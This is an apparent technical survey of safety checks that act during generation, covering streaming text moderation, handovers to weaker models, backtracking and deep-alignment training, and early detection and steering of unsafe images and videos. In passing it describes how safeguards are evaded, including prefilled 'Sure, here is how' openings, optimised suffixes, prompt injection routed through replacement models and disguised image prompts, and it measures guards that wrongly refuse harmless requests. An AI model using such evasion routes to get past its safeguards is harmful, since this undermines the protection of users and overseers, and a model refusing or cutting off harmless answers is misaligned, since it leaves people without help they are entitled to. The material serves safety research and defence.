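When a classifier stops Claude partway through an answer, the developer's program receives the text so far and the stop reason "refusal" instead of one indicating that the answer is complete. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Refusals and fallback*, says to discard any partial text. The response usually includes a policy area too, such as "cyber" or "bio". In September 2025, Anthropic supplied only the stop reason and left developers to write their own message to the user.

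A refusal is technically a successful response, so Anthropic warns that error-rate monitoring will miss it. A developer who overlooks this could display a partial answer as if it were complete.

The customer pays for the request and for all the text produced before the stop. If the alarm comes at token 320, the bill includes 320 tokens that the developer is supposed to throw away. A refusal before the first token is free in some policy areas, including cybersecurity. Anthropic charges for such refusals in biology, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. It does so to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose these three areas because it measures few false alarms there.

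The stop also affects the rest of the conversation, because refusals continue until the developer removes or rephrases the refused turn or clears the history. Anthropic's sample code clears the whole history, so a false alarm forty messages into a conversation would erase all forty.

### Holding text back until it passes

Buffering keeps text off the screen until a check approves it. In a sample configuration from NVIDIA, the software checks 200 tokens at a time and keeps 50 earlier tokens as context. At 50 tokens a second, a chunk takes four seconds to fill, so the first words appear after a little over four seconds instead of more than twenty. The harm at token 300 falls in the second chunk, so the reader never sees any of that chunk, including the 100 harmless tokens at its start.

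With chunks of 128 tokens, the first words appear after about 2.6 seconds and the reader receives 256 tokens before the stop. NVIDIA recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need a lot of context, such as detecting invented facts, and warns that smaller chunks can miss violations that span more than one chunk. SentGuard's chunks of about ten tokens cut the wait to a fraction of a second, but they give the guard little new text at each check.

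NVIDIA's sample configuration also turns on a setting that shows tokens immediately and checks them once a chunk is full. With this setting, the second check in the example would begin at token 400, when about 100 tokens of the harmful passage are already on the screen. The software inserts an error message into the stream, and the developer's application has to deal with the text already shown.

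### Taking text back

Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* recommends that when a check finds a threat, the application should immediately stop generation and either remove the harmful text already on the screen or replace it with a prepared reply. The guide provides for removing displayed text even though its design checks each segment before display, possibly because a later segment can make an earlier one harmful, as when the last ingredient turns a list of chemicals into a recipe.

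Alibaba offers two ways to divide the text. The application can send each new block of N characters once, or send the latest N characters whenever X new ones have arrived. With N at 200 and X at 50, the second method checks most characters four times, with different surrounding text each time. This gives the guard more context and shortens the wait, but it takes about four times as much checking and gives a harmless passage more chances to trigger an alarm.

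Withdrawal may protect human readers better than expected, because most people read about four words a second, while the model in the example writes nearly ten times as fast. If the application removes a passage two seconds after it appears, a person has probably read only a few words of it. Withdrawal protects much less against someone who wants the harmful text, because a screen recording or a simple script can save everything the server sends.

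### Handing over to another model

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that pass some requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. Users are told about each handover. According to the company's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no handovers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of the newest models in this line, also describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards for Fable 5.2.

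The handover is optional for developers who use the API. If the developer streams the text, Anthropic's software marks where the alarm occurred, and the second model continues from the partial text. Everything the user has already received remains valid. Without streaming, the software drops the partial text and the second model answers from the beginning.

In the running example, a streamed handover at token 320 would keep the 300 harmless tokens but also leave about 20 harmful ones on the screen, and the second model would have to continue from the flagged passage. A handover without streaming avoids both problems, but the user has to wait for two attempts.

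After a handover, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the second model for about an hour if they also have the option enabled. This avoids repeated refusals, but one false alarm can lower the quality of many later answers. If the second model is overloaded, the user still gets the refusal. The second model can also refuse. A developer can list at most three replacements, and Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted replacements for Fable 5.1.

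Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives a rough measure of how these safeguards affect performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks mostly in science and engineering, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The gap is about twice its standard error, if the errors in the two scores are independent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards intervened, according to a footnote quoted in paddo's blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that analysed the system card for the previous model, Fable 5, reports that 20.9% of that model's attempts at Terminal-Bench switched to Opus 4.8 partway through.

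Handing requests to a replacement model can also make the whole system less safe. paddo quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 with its replacements measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the replacements answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. In one test with instructions hidden in material that a coding agent reads, 64% of requests went to a replacement, and every successful attack came through those rather than the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself. The test doesn't show how much weaker the replacements are, because the classifiers sent them the requests that looked most dangerous.

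Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that many harmless ones would go to the weaker model. In August, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier reduced biology handovers by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable now mostly answers questions about symptoms and laboratory results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which by then was Opus 5. The 85% figure covers all biology handovers, so it does not give the share of harmless questions that the classifier still flags.

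### Training a model to start again

A model can also learn to abandon a bad answer on its own. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a reset token to the model's vocabulary and trained the model on examples that contain the beginning of an unsafe answer, the reset token and then a safe answer. The training rewards the model for producing the reset token and the safe answer, but not the unsafe beginning. A second training stage teaches it to prefer resetting after an unsafe beginning but not after a safe one. When the deployed model produces the token, the software deletes the partial answer before it and shows only the new answer.

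Backtracking reduced Llama 3 8B's share of unsafe answers from 6.1% to 1.5% without making the model less helpful in the researchers' tests. It also gave some protection against four kinds of attack that the training had not included. Backtracking replaces the external alarm, but in a streaming product the user may see the text before the reset, so the operator still has to decide whether to buffer text before displaying it or withdraw it afterwards.

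Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained a model to recover from a harmful start without deleting anything. They had found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. An attacker who writes those tokens for the model, such as "Sure, here is how", can therefore often get it to continue. The training examples begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch abruptly to a refusal.

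When given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the original Llama 2 7B chat model gave harmful answers in 51.5% of cases, compared with 2.9% after the new training. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The improvement was smaller against attacks that add an optimised string of characters to the request, whose success rate on one benchmark fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's win rate in a test of general usefulness dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

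*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a later method that needs no retraining, inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. Models have learned to either refuse or comply right after this marker, so repeating it gives them another chance to refuse. Across several families of open models, refusal rates were close to 100% when attackers had supplied dozens to thousands of harmful tokens. The method also cut the average success rate of several well-known attacks that manipulate the request to below 3%.

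Recovery also matters for handovers, because a model that takes over mid-stream starts from text it didn't write, as in these attacks. Recovery limits how much harmful text a model produces, but if the model refuses after 100 harmful tokens, only a buffer or deletion keeps those tokens from the reader.

### Guiding the choice of each token

Guided decoding uses a safety score while the model is choosing its words, before there is any harmful passage to remove. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) take the most probable next tokens and have a reward model, trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, score the text with each of them added. They then choose according to

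score = log(probability of the token) + w × reward

where w sets how much the reward counts. If w is zero, the model writes as usual. If it is very large, the reward model in effect picks the words and the text can become unnatural. The method raised the average reward by 19.56% compared with ordinary decoding. That is weak evidence by itself, since the method searches for text with a high reward. GPT-4, as an independent judge, rated the guided answers better or equally good in 64.33% of comparisons.

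Future risk gives a more principled rule. Let V be the current risk that the complete answer will be harmful, and let V′ be the risk after adding a particular token. Multiply that token's probability by

(1 − V′) / (1 − V)

Suppose the model would choose token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4, and the risk is 0.5 after A and 0.05 after B. The current risk is the weighted average, 0.32. The rule reduces the probability of A to 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.68, or about 0.44, and raises that of B to about 0.56. Over a whole answer, the numerator at each step cancels the denominator at the next. If V were exact, harmful answers would have zero probability and every harmless answer would become more likely by the same factor, so the model would write just as it does when its answers happen to be harmless.

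Real scores are only estimates, and a detector that recognises the onset of harm doesn't supply V at all. The rule also has no effect before the critical window, while all the likely next tokens carry the same risk. If every possible answer is harmful, the system needs to refuse rather than steer. Scoring ten candidates at each step can take ten times as many guard decisions as scoring only the chosen token. C-SafeGen, described earlier, works claim by claim instead.

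### Harmless answers that sound harmful

All of these responses do damage when the alarm is false. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) provides 250 safe questions for studying mistaken refusals. The questions resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (end a running program). Other researchers later collected answers to such questions to test guards. Kavumba and colleagues found false positive rates of roughly 4.5% to 7% for streaming guards on the harmless answers.

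Small differences on this test deserve little weight. The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream had a false positive rate of 4.6% in strict mode and 5.4% in loose mode. The loose rate should be no higher than the strict rate, because loose mode by definition flags only part of what strict mode flags.

Newer tests are harder. The table gives the rates of unnecessary refusals that Wang and colleagues measured for three guards on answers written by GPT-4o. One of the guards, FreoStream, adds a second check to the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream. The other two don't have that check.

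| Test | Smallest streaming guard | Largest streaming guard | FreoStream |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OR-Bench-Hard-1K | 49.9% | 22.7% | 11.6% |
| FalseReject | 17.6% | 10.8% | 9.1% |
| MorBench | 14.6% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| OverBench | 31.4% | 10.2% | 6.6% |

So the same guard can seem cautious on one test and almost unusable on another. These rates are also weak evidence about ordinary traffic, because the test designers chose requests that sound dangerous.

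FreoStream's advantage was smaller when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers. The average rate was 9.4% for FreoStream, 11.3% for the largest streaming guard and 19.4% for the smallest. On OR-Bench-Hard-1K, FreoStream still refused 24.4% of harmless requests.

Wang and colleagues also added their method to the largest guard and report that unnecessary refusals fell from 16.7% to 6.9%. But in their main comparisons, that guard's rate was about 11% with either model. Measured from 11%, the improvement would be less than half as large.

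The second check also takes time, because it can generate up to 1,024 tokens of prediction and reasoning while the answer continues. If the check takes two seconds, the model in the running example writes another 100 tokens, which the operator must either hold back or risk showing. Using a second check to reduce false stops may therefore delay stopping answers that are harmful.

### What a reader loses

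Stopping a harmless answer counts as one false positive whether it happens at the first word or just before the end, but the damage can be quite different. If the system refuses at the start, the reader knows to look elsewhere, whereas if it stops halfway through, the reader may have enough information to act but lack what they need to do so safely.

An answer about removing mould might explain how to dilute and apply bleach, then warn the reader never to mix it with a cleaner that contains ammonia, because the mixture releases toxic gas. The warning contains the most alarming words, so a guard that reacts to keywords is most likely to stop the answer there, leaving the reader with the instructions but not the warning. The same could happen to the maximum dose of a medicine or advice on when to call an ambulance.

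This harm is plausible but unmeasured. The tests of streaming guards described here measure how often a system stops harmless answers, but not how often the missing part contained a warning or what readers did next. A researcher could get a first estimate by cutting off harmless medical and household answers where each guard raises an alarm, then asking experts whether the partial answer is more dangerous than either the full answer or no answer. Until then, discarding the partial answer, as Anthropic advises, seems safer for such topics than leaving it on the screen.

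Other losses are just as poorly measured. A reader may take an unexplained stop for a technical fault and ask again, or infer that an innocent question was improper. A computer program cut off halfway may fail to run, or run without its error checks. People with legitimate but sensitive questions, such as nurses and security engineers, probably bear more of these losses than others.

User research so far mostly concerns complete refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants judge 3,840 pairs of questions and replies. The style of the reply affected participants' opinions far more than their reasons for asking did. Replies that gave general information but left out the details needed to act on it reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Users might also prefer a short, safe overview to a flat refusal when a system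 stops an answer partway, but the participants judged only finished replies, not answers that broke off or vanished as they were reading.

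## Detecting unsafe images from early denoising steps

A half-written answer is readable, but a picture can look like static after 10 of 50 denoising steps, even though much of its content may already be settled. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2026) gave Stable Diffusion a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first step only, then switched to a prompt about a dog on grass. The finished picture still contained blood. This is a single example, but it fits the finding that coarse features are determined in early critical windows.

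### Estimating the finished picture

Developers train most current models by mixing noise, in known proportions, with a compressed version of each picture, called the latent state. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

z = √a × z₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

Here z₀ is the clean latent state, ε is random noise and z is the mixture. The number a is close to 0 when generation begins and close to 1 when it ends. The network receives z and predicts the noise. Writing ε̂ for that prediction, putting it in place of ε and solving for the clean state gives

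ẑ₀ = (z − √(1 − a) × ε̂) / √a

The estimate takes almost no extra computation, because the network has to predict the noise at every step anyway.

Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the mixture is z = t × z₀ + (1 − t) × ε and the network predicts the velocity v = z₀ − ε. The estimate is then ẑ₀ = z + (1 − t) × v̂, where v̂ is the predicted velocity. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows an example from a nine-step generator. By the third or fourth step, the decoded estimate contained a recognisable scene, while the current state was still visibly noisy.

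Early estimates are blurred because each is roughly the average of all the clean pictures that could have led to the current state, and early on these include many different pictures. The network predicts an average because training penalises the squared error of the predicted noise, and the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possibilities.

For example, a pixel might be white (+1) or black (−1) with equal probability. If a is 0.01 and the noisy value is 0.5, the best estimate is about 0.05, a mid-grey that the pixel can never be. If a is 0.9 and the noisy value is 0.95, the estimate is almost exactly 1. The formula also makes an error in the predicted noise about ten times as large in the estimate when a is 0.01, but shrinks it to a third of its size when a is 0.9.

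This average differs from future risk, which is the average of a judge's scores over the possible pictures. A detector that uses the estimate scores the average picture instead. If half the possible pictures show a naked figure and half a clothed one, the average is a blurry image that a classifier for finished photographs could place in either class. A detector has to learn from such blurry images what they usually turn into.

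### Four signals inside the generator

The noisy state can contain more information about the final image than the blurred estimate shows, especially if the sampler adds no further randomness. Developers have therefore tried several other signals.

The simplest signal for detecting unsafe images is the predicted noise. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) presents IGD, a detector that classifies this noise directly. In tests with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the predicted noise for unsafe prompts stayed similar even when attackers disguised the wording to get past text filters.

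Wukong, the detector by Liu and colleagues, uses features from inside the network at step 10. Stable Diffusion has layers that match regions of the picture with words in the prompt. Wukong reuses the trained weights of one such layer but replaces the user's words with seven unsafe concepts, such as "violence" and "sexual". A small classifier then estimates the probability of each kind of content, and the system stops generating the image if the highest probability exceeds a threshold.

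Wukong's AUROC was above 0.7 at the first step on all three of the researchers' prompt collections, and it peaked within the first ten steps. At step 10 it was between 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.78 to 0.84 for the best text filter. The researchers describe Wukong as about as accurate as filters for finished images, but they did not measure the accuracy of any such filter.

FlowGuard turns the latent state into a small, rough picture. The generator's own decoder is a large neural network, so running it repeatedly takes a lot of time and memory. FlowGuard replaces it with a linear formula, picture = W × z + b, where z is the latent state and W and b are fitted from examples. Yang and colleagues found that 100 pairs of latent states and pictures were enough for the formula to produce recognisable pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. In their measurements, decoding time fell from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds.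 FlowGuard then removes fine detail, which at this stage is mostly noise, and passes the result to an image classifier.

FlowGuard converts every generator's latent state into an ordinary picture, so one classifier can serve many generators. A new generator needs only its own W and b. The classifier's training begins with nearly finished pictures and gradually adds noisier ones. At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard's F1 was 0.86 to 0.90 on five generators from its training data and 0.74 to 0.88 on four it had not been trained on. On two of those four, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it caught only about 65% of unsafe pictures.

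Based on the reported precision, recall and test sizes, FlowGuard wrongly flagged about 8% of safe pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, 21% from PixArt and 27% from Qwen-Image. The paper's main reported improvement, more than 30% in F1, is over detectors that were not trained on noisy pictures. One of them, a classifier for finished images, flagged every picture in the test. FlowGuard also decodes the noisy state instead of the clean estimate, which makes the task harder for these detectors.

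At each step, many image generators run their network twice from the same noisy state, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference to make the picture fit the prompt more closely. CSTI, the detector by Li and colleagues that decides once after step 15 of 50, reuses these two runs. It subtracts the activations of the unprompted run from those of the prompted one. Since both runs start from the same noise, the subtraction should remove much of the noise's influence and leave mainly the prompt's.

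The difference is still a large set of numbers, so CSTI summarises each channel (one type of feature, measured across the whole picture) by its mean and its root mean square. If a channel's differences at four positions are 3, −3, 1 and −1, the mean is 0, as if the prompt had changed nothing, but the root mean square is about 2.2. CSTI caught 85.9% of unsafe prompts using the mean alone, 82.6% using the root mean square alone, and 94.5% using both.

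### One decision after step 15

CSTI combines the summaries from steps 5, 10 and 15 and scores them with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Li and colleagues trained a separate version for each generator and each type of content, using 144 examples of the unsafe concept, 256 harmless examples and no attack prompts. They tested CSTI on six collections of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts, several of which were designed to get past safety measures.

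The table gives the recall of three detectors at a false positive rate of 5%, with nudity and violence weighted equally.

| Generator | IGD (predicted noise) | Wukong (internal features) | CSTI (prompted minus unprompted) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 90.8% | 84.2% | 94.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.1% | 86.9% | 94.8% |
| SDXL | 83.8% | 80.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 75.9% | 77.6% | 92.4% |
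| Z-Image | 79.8% | 76.2% | 95.8% |

The three filters that check only the prompt caught between 25% and 43%, so the generator's internal signals help greatly in detecting disguised requests. CSTI had the highest recall in 37 of the 40 combinations of generator and prompt collection. Its lowest recall was 78.4%, for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a set of attack prompts called MMA-Diffusion. The comparison somewhat favours CSTI on the two newest generators, because they use transformers and Wukong, which was built for the older U-Net design, had to be adapted.

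A check as early as step 5 detects most unsafe prompts. At the same false positive rate of 5%, recall at step 5 alone was 88.4% for nudity and 85.2% for violence. Overall recall was 92.2% with step 15 alone and 94.5% with all three steps combined. Waiting until step 15 and combining the readings therefore catches roughly half of the unsafe prompts that a check at step 5 would miss.

### Thresholds and false stops

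To compare detectors at a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, the researchers set each threshold on the same 300 harmless prompts they used to measure false positives. An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the traffic, so the paper includes a second test with thresholds set on 200 separate harmless prompts. In that test, CSTI stops an image only if at most 14 of the 200 prompts score at least as high, which should limit false positives to 7.5% on average.

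In this test, the combined detector had an average false positive rate of 4.2%. Single-step detectors had rates of 15.9% at step 5, 13.5% at step 10 and 10.4% at step 15. The guarantee should hold at every step as long as the calibration and test prompts come from the same distribution, and a weak signal should reduce recall rather than raise the false positive rate. With 200 calibration prompts, chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 7.5% to 15.9%, so the two sets of harmless prompts probably differed in a way that affected the single-step detectors more.

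Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones are a harder test. On 1,600 such prompts from the OVERT collection, CSTI wrongly stopped 5.27% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.25% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. IGD and Wukong wrongly stopped between 15.8% and 20.4%. DAG, which looks for regions of the picture matching an unsafe concept, did about as well as CSTI, with 7.8% and 8.1%, but its recall in the main test was only 49% and 60%.

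Before this test, Li and colleagues adapted CSTI and the other trainable detectors using 200 further OVERT examples. They don't report how many attacks the adapted CSTI catches. The 5.27% and the recall of about 95% may therefore come from different versions of CSTI, and a single version may not achieve both.

### Unsafe prompts and safe pictures

CSTI's labels describe the prompt, regardless of whether the finished picture would be unsafe. Li and colleagues chose this deliberately and argue that even a failed attack can spoil the picture.

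Unsafe prompts often produce safe pictures. Liu and colleagues' dataset contains 7,640 prompts written to produce unsafe scenes, with ten pictures per prompt, each generated from different random starting noise. About 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture, but only 54% of the pictures were unsafe. Among the prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture, about 40% of the pictures were therefore safe. In one example, the same prompt about two lovers produced a harmless close-up of hands and, with different starting noise, a picture labelled sexual.

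Newer generators often fail to produce the unsafe images that attack prompts are written to elicit. *InGuard* reports that MMA-Diffusion prompts produced pornographic images only 11% of the time on Z-Image-Turbo, a faster version of Z-Image. CSTI flagged 93% of such prompts on the full Z-Image. If the two versions behave alike, at most about 11 of every 93 images CSTI stopped would have been pornographic. The comparison is also rough because the judge in *InGuard* counted only explicit images. The attacks were designed against older models, on which they may succeed more often.

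The other detectors (FlowGuard, Wukong and the one in *InGuard*) were trained on labels of the finished pictures, which are more suitable for predicting the outcome. Human annotators also labelled FlowGuard's test pictures, whereas Wukong's labels came mainly from an AI model.

Even when the labels describe the finished picture, a detector can do well by recognising suspicious prompts rather than forecasting the picture. Wukong's dataset would allow a stricter test of whether the detector scores unsafe pictures higher than safe ones from the same prompt. A detector that recognises only the prompt would do no better than chance. Liu and colleagues pooled pictures from different prompts to calculate their AUROC, so it doesn't separate forecasting the picture from recognising the prompt.

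### Video

Video diffusion models generally denoise all the frames of a clip together, so an early check covers a rough version of the whole clip, not just the beginning as with text. An early check can also save more time on a video than on an image, because videos take far longer to generate.

Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, tested this on three open models that are now fairly old. They recruited people online to label the finished videos from one model, then used those labels to annotate videos from the other two themselves. They trained a separate detector for each of the 50 denoising steps and each of five types of unsafe content. Each detector checks a decoded estimate of the clean video. The system classifies the video as unsafe if a high enough share of steps are flagged.

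The table compares deciding after one step with deciding after 20 steps, which requires flags on at least 60% of those steps.

| Model | Safe videos wrongly flagged, 1 step | Unsafe videos caught, 1 step | Safe videos wrongly flagged, 20 steps | Unsafe videos caught, 20 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MagicTime | 32% | 95% | 2% | 99% |
| AnimateDiff | 27% | 98% | 12% | 95% |
| VideoCrafter | 46% | 89% | 13% | 94% |

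After one denoising step, the detectors caught most unsafe videos, but they also flagged between a quarter and a half of the safe ones. Waiting for more steps mainly reduced these false alarms. VideoCrafter did worst at the first step, where its estimate was still too chaotic to show coherent content.

The rule for combining steps mattered as much as the number of steps. For VideoCrafter, requiring flags at all 20 steps eliminated false alarms but reduced recall to 66%. Requiring flags at 30% of the steps raised recall to 98% but wrongly flagged 44% of safe videos. When only three steps were checked, requiring flags at all three gave 80% recall and a 13% false positive rate. A strict rule works better with a few checks than with many, because a single miss lets an unsafe video through and each additional check is another chance to miss.

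### Image editing

When a user asks a model to edit a picture, unsafe content can come from the picture as well as the instructions. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how strongly different inputs influence the output at each step. It measures attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input, averaged over ten prompts.

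In the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev, the prompt had most of its influence in the first three steps. After that, the model mainly refined what was already in the picture. In the editing model FLUX.1-Kontext, the reference picture remained the strongest influence through most of the steps, and the output attended mainly to itself only in the last few.

The attention pattern suggests that an early check that finds nothing unsafe is less reassuring in image editing than in text-to-image generation, because unsafe content from the reference image can keep entering the output after the check. This evidence is indirect, since a large attention weight doesn't show exactly what content the model copied. An early alarm can still be reliable, and the researchers could locate unsafe regions of the output within the first steps in both tasks.

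CSTI may miss some unsafe images when a model edits a reference picture. If the model uses the reference in both the prompted and the unprompted run, subtracting one from the other could cancel much of the reference's contribution. An unsafe reference with an innocent instruction might then barely show in the difference. This is a conjecture, because Li and colleagues tested only generation from text.

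In image editing, the reference image is already finished, so the operator can check it with an ordinary image classifier before generation begins. This catches unsafe reference images but not instructions that turn a harmless photograph into an unsafe one, so the operator still has to check the output.

### What early stopping gains if nobody sees the draft

Stopping an unsafe image early mainly reduces computation and lets the system refuse sooner. It doesn't reduce the user's exposure to unsafe content the way streaming moderation does, because most image products show only the finished picture, which an operator can check before display.

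CSTI reduced generation time for stopped images by 61% to 72%, from 2.7 to 0.8 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 62 to 23 seconds on Z-Image. But if the system stops 1% of requests, total generation time falls by less than 1%, and the check still has to run on the other 99%.

Wukong's classifier takes 0.124 seconds on the researchers' hardware, and stopping at step 10 saves about 6 seconds of generation. Adding this check to an existing system therefore saves time overall only if it stops more than about 2% of requests. If it replaces a check on the finished image that takes equally long, every correct stop saves time.

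Whether an early check can replace one on the finished picture depends on how much accuracy is lost. *InGuard* makes the most direct comparison, using five generators that take between 9 and 20 steps. A detector that used the clean estimate from about halfway through denoising scored 0.26 to 1.71 F1 points lower than a similar detector for finished pictures. It also wrongly flagged slightly more harmless pictures on all five generators, for example 5.5% instead of 4.0% on HunyuanImage. Stopping at that point skips 50% to 56% of the denoising steps, but may save a smaller share of the total time because text encoding and the check itself also take time.

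If the operator reliably checks finished pictures, early stops should be rare. The final check would block an unsafe picture anyway, so stopping after step 15 of 50 saves only the remaining 35 steps. Suppose the operator considers losing a harmless picture as bad as wasting the computation for ten pictures, or 500 steps. An early stop is then worthwhile only if the probability that the picture is unsafe exceeds 500 / (500 + 35), or about 93%, because below that the expected loss outweighs the expected saving.

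The thresholds in the published tests are low enough to stop many safe images. If 1% of requests are unsafe, a detector with 94.5% recall and a 5% false positive rate is right in only about 16% of its stops. An operator with a good final check could set a much higher threshold, stop only the clearest cases early and check the other images once they are finished. A lower threshold makes more sense if the system corrects flagged images instead of discarding them.

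## Steering an image away from unsafe content as it forms

When a system detects unsafe content in a partly generated image, it can steer the image away from that content instead of stopping generation. Most methods do this by adding a safety term to classifier-free guidance, the technique many image generators use to make an image match its prompt. The user still gets an image, so a false alarm is less disruptive than it would be if generation stopped, but it is also harder to notice.

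### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance is the reason many generators predict the noise twice at each denoising step, with and without the prompt. One network can do both because its developers leave out some of the captions during training. Earlier methods needed a separate classifier to steer towards the prompt, hence the name. If p is the prediction with the prompt and n the prediction without it, the generator uses

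guided prediction = n + s × (p − n)

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a guidance scale s of 7.5 by default. A prediction consists of thousands of numbers. If n is 0.2 and p is 0.3 for one of them, the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95, so guidance increases the prompt's effect on that number from 0.1 to 0.75.

Many generators also accept a *negative prompt*, which describes what to leave out. The prediction for this text replaces n in the formula, so guidance moves the picture towards the prompt and away from the unwanted content.

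### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, introduced a method (SLD) that later work still uses as a baseline. It adds a third prediction, u, for a fixed list of unwanted concepts such as violence, nudity and drug use:

guided prediction = n + s × (p − n − m × (u − n))

The difference u − n points towards unsafe content, and m sets how much of it to subtract. SLD calculates m separately for each number in the prediction. If p − u is at or above a threshold, m is 0. Otherwise m is the absolute value of p − u times a large constant, capped at 1. (The printed formula has a minimum of 1, but the text describes a cap.) In the example above, if u is 0.32, the threshold is 0.01 and the constant is 1,000, then m is 1 and the guided prediction drops from 0.95 to 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.12) = 0.05.

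The threshold is meant to limit the correction to places where the prompt pulls towards unsafe content, but it is a crude test because it ignores direction. Suppose n is 0. If u is 0.3 and p is −0.2, the prompt pulls away from unsafe content, but SLD still intervenes because p − u is −0.5. If u is −0.3 and p is −0.2, the prompt pulls towards unsafe content, but SLD does nothing at most settings because p − u is 0.1.

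SLD also has a warm-up period, a number of initial steps in which it applies no correction. The overall composition forms during these steps, so the correction mainly changes details. The third feature, momentum, adds a running average of earlier corrections to the current one, which strengthens the correction wherever successive steps push in the same direction. This average builds up even during the warm-up, so SLD can correct strongly afterwards if unsafe content already fills much of the picture.

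The researchers tested four settings on I2P, their collection of 4,703 real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. They generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column gives the FID, which measures how much the statistics of two sets of pictures differ, in this case between real photographs and pictures generated from ordinary captions. A lower FID is better.

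| Setting | Warm-up steps | Threshold | Inappropriate pictures | FID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 9% | 18.76 |

Many of the remaining 9% may be harmless, because the automatic classifiers wrongly flag pictures at about that rate. For prompts that led to nudity, the medium setting might add a bikini, and the stronger settings might add something closer to a dress. The settings also differ in strength and momentum, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the warm-up.

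Schramowski and colleagues conclude from a user study that people slightly preferred the steered pictures. Participants rated the steered picture's quality as better than or equal to the original's in about 63% of comparisons, so they preferred the original in about 37%. The conclusion therefore holds only if fewer than about 26% of comparisons were ties.

### Too early and too late

Coarse features settle first, so an early correction can change the layout or the subject, while a late one may come after the unwanted object has formed. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, measured this with everyday objects, running Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps. For one pair of prompts, removing the object took about ten steps of negative prompting starting at step 1, but only about four starting at step 6. After about step 11, the negative prompt could no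 longer remove the object.

Starting the negative prompt early was inefficient because it had nothing to act on yet. For nouns such as "glasses", its influence peaked around step 5, once it was clear where the object would go. In failed attempts, the negative prompt began acting on the right area only around step 8, when the object was almost complete, and changed little more than fine details.

A very early correction can create the object it is meant to prevent. In one case, using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps put glasses in a picture that would otherwise have had none. Ban and colleagues suggest that subtracting a pattern from a plain background leaves a trace of its shape, just as adding it would. The network then develops that trace into an object, and continues to do so after the negative prompt is removed because its predictions change little from one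 step to the next.

The researchers chose to apply negative prompting only during steps 5 to 15 and tested this on prompts from six datasets. According to ratings by GPT-4V, an AI model that can assess pictures, negative prompting removed the object in 54% of cases when limited to these steps and in 63% when applied throughout. (The table's caption swaps these figures, but the paper's own ratio of 85% fits only this order.) Human judges put the rates at 65% and 80%. GPT-4V rated the picture from the limited version as closer to the original in 83% of comparisons. Limiting the correction to the middle steps therefore preserved more of the picture but lost about a seventh of the successful removals, by GPT-4V's ratings.

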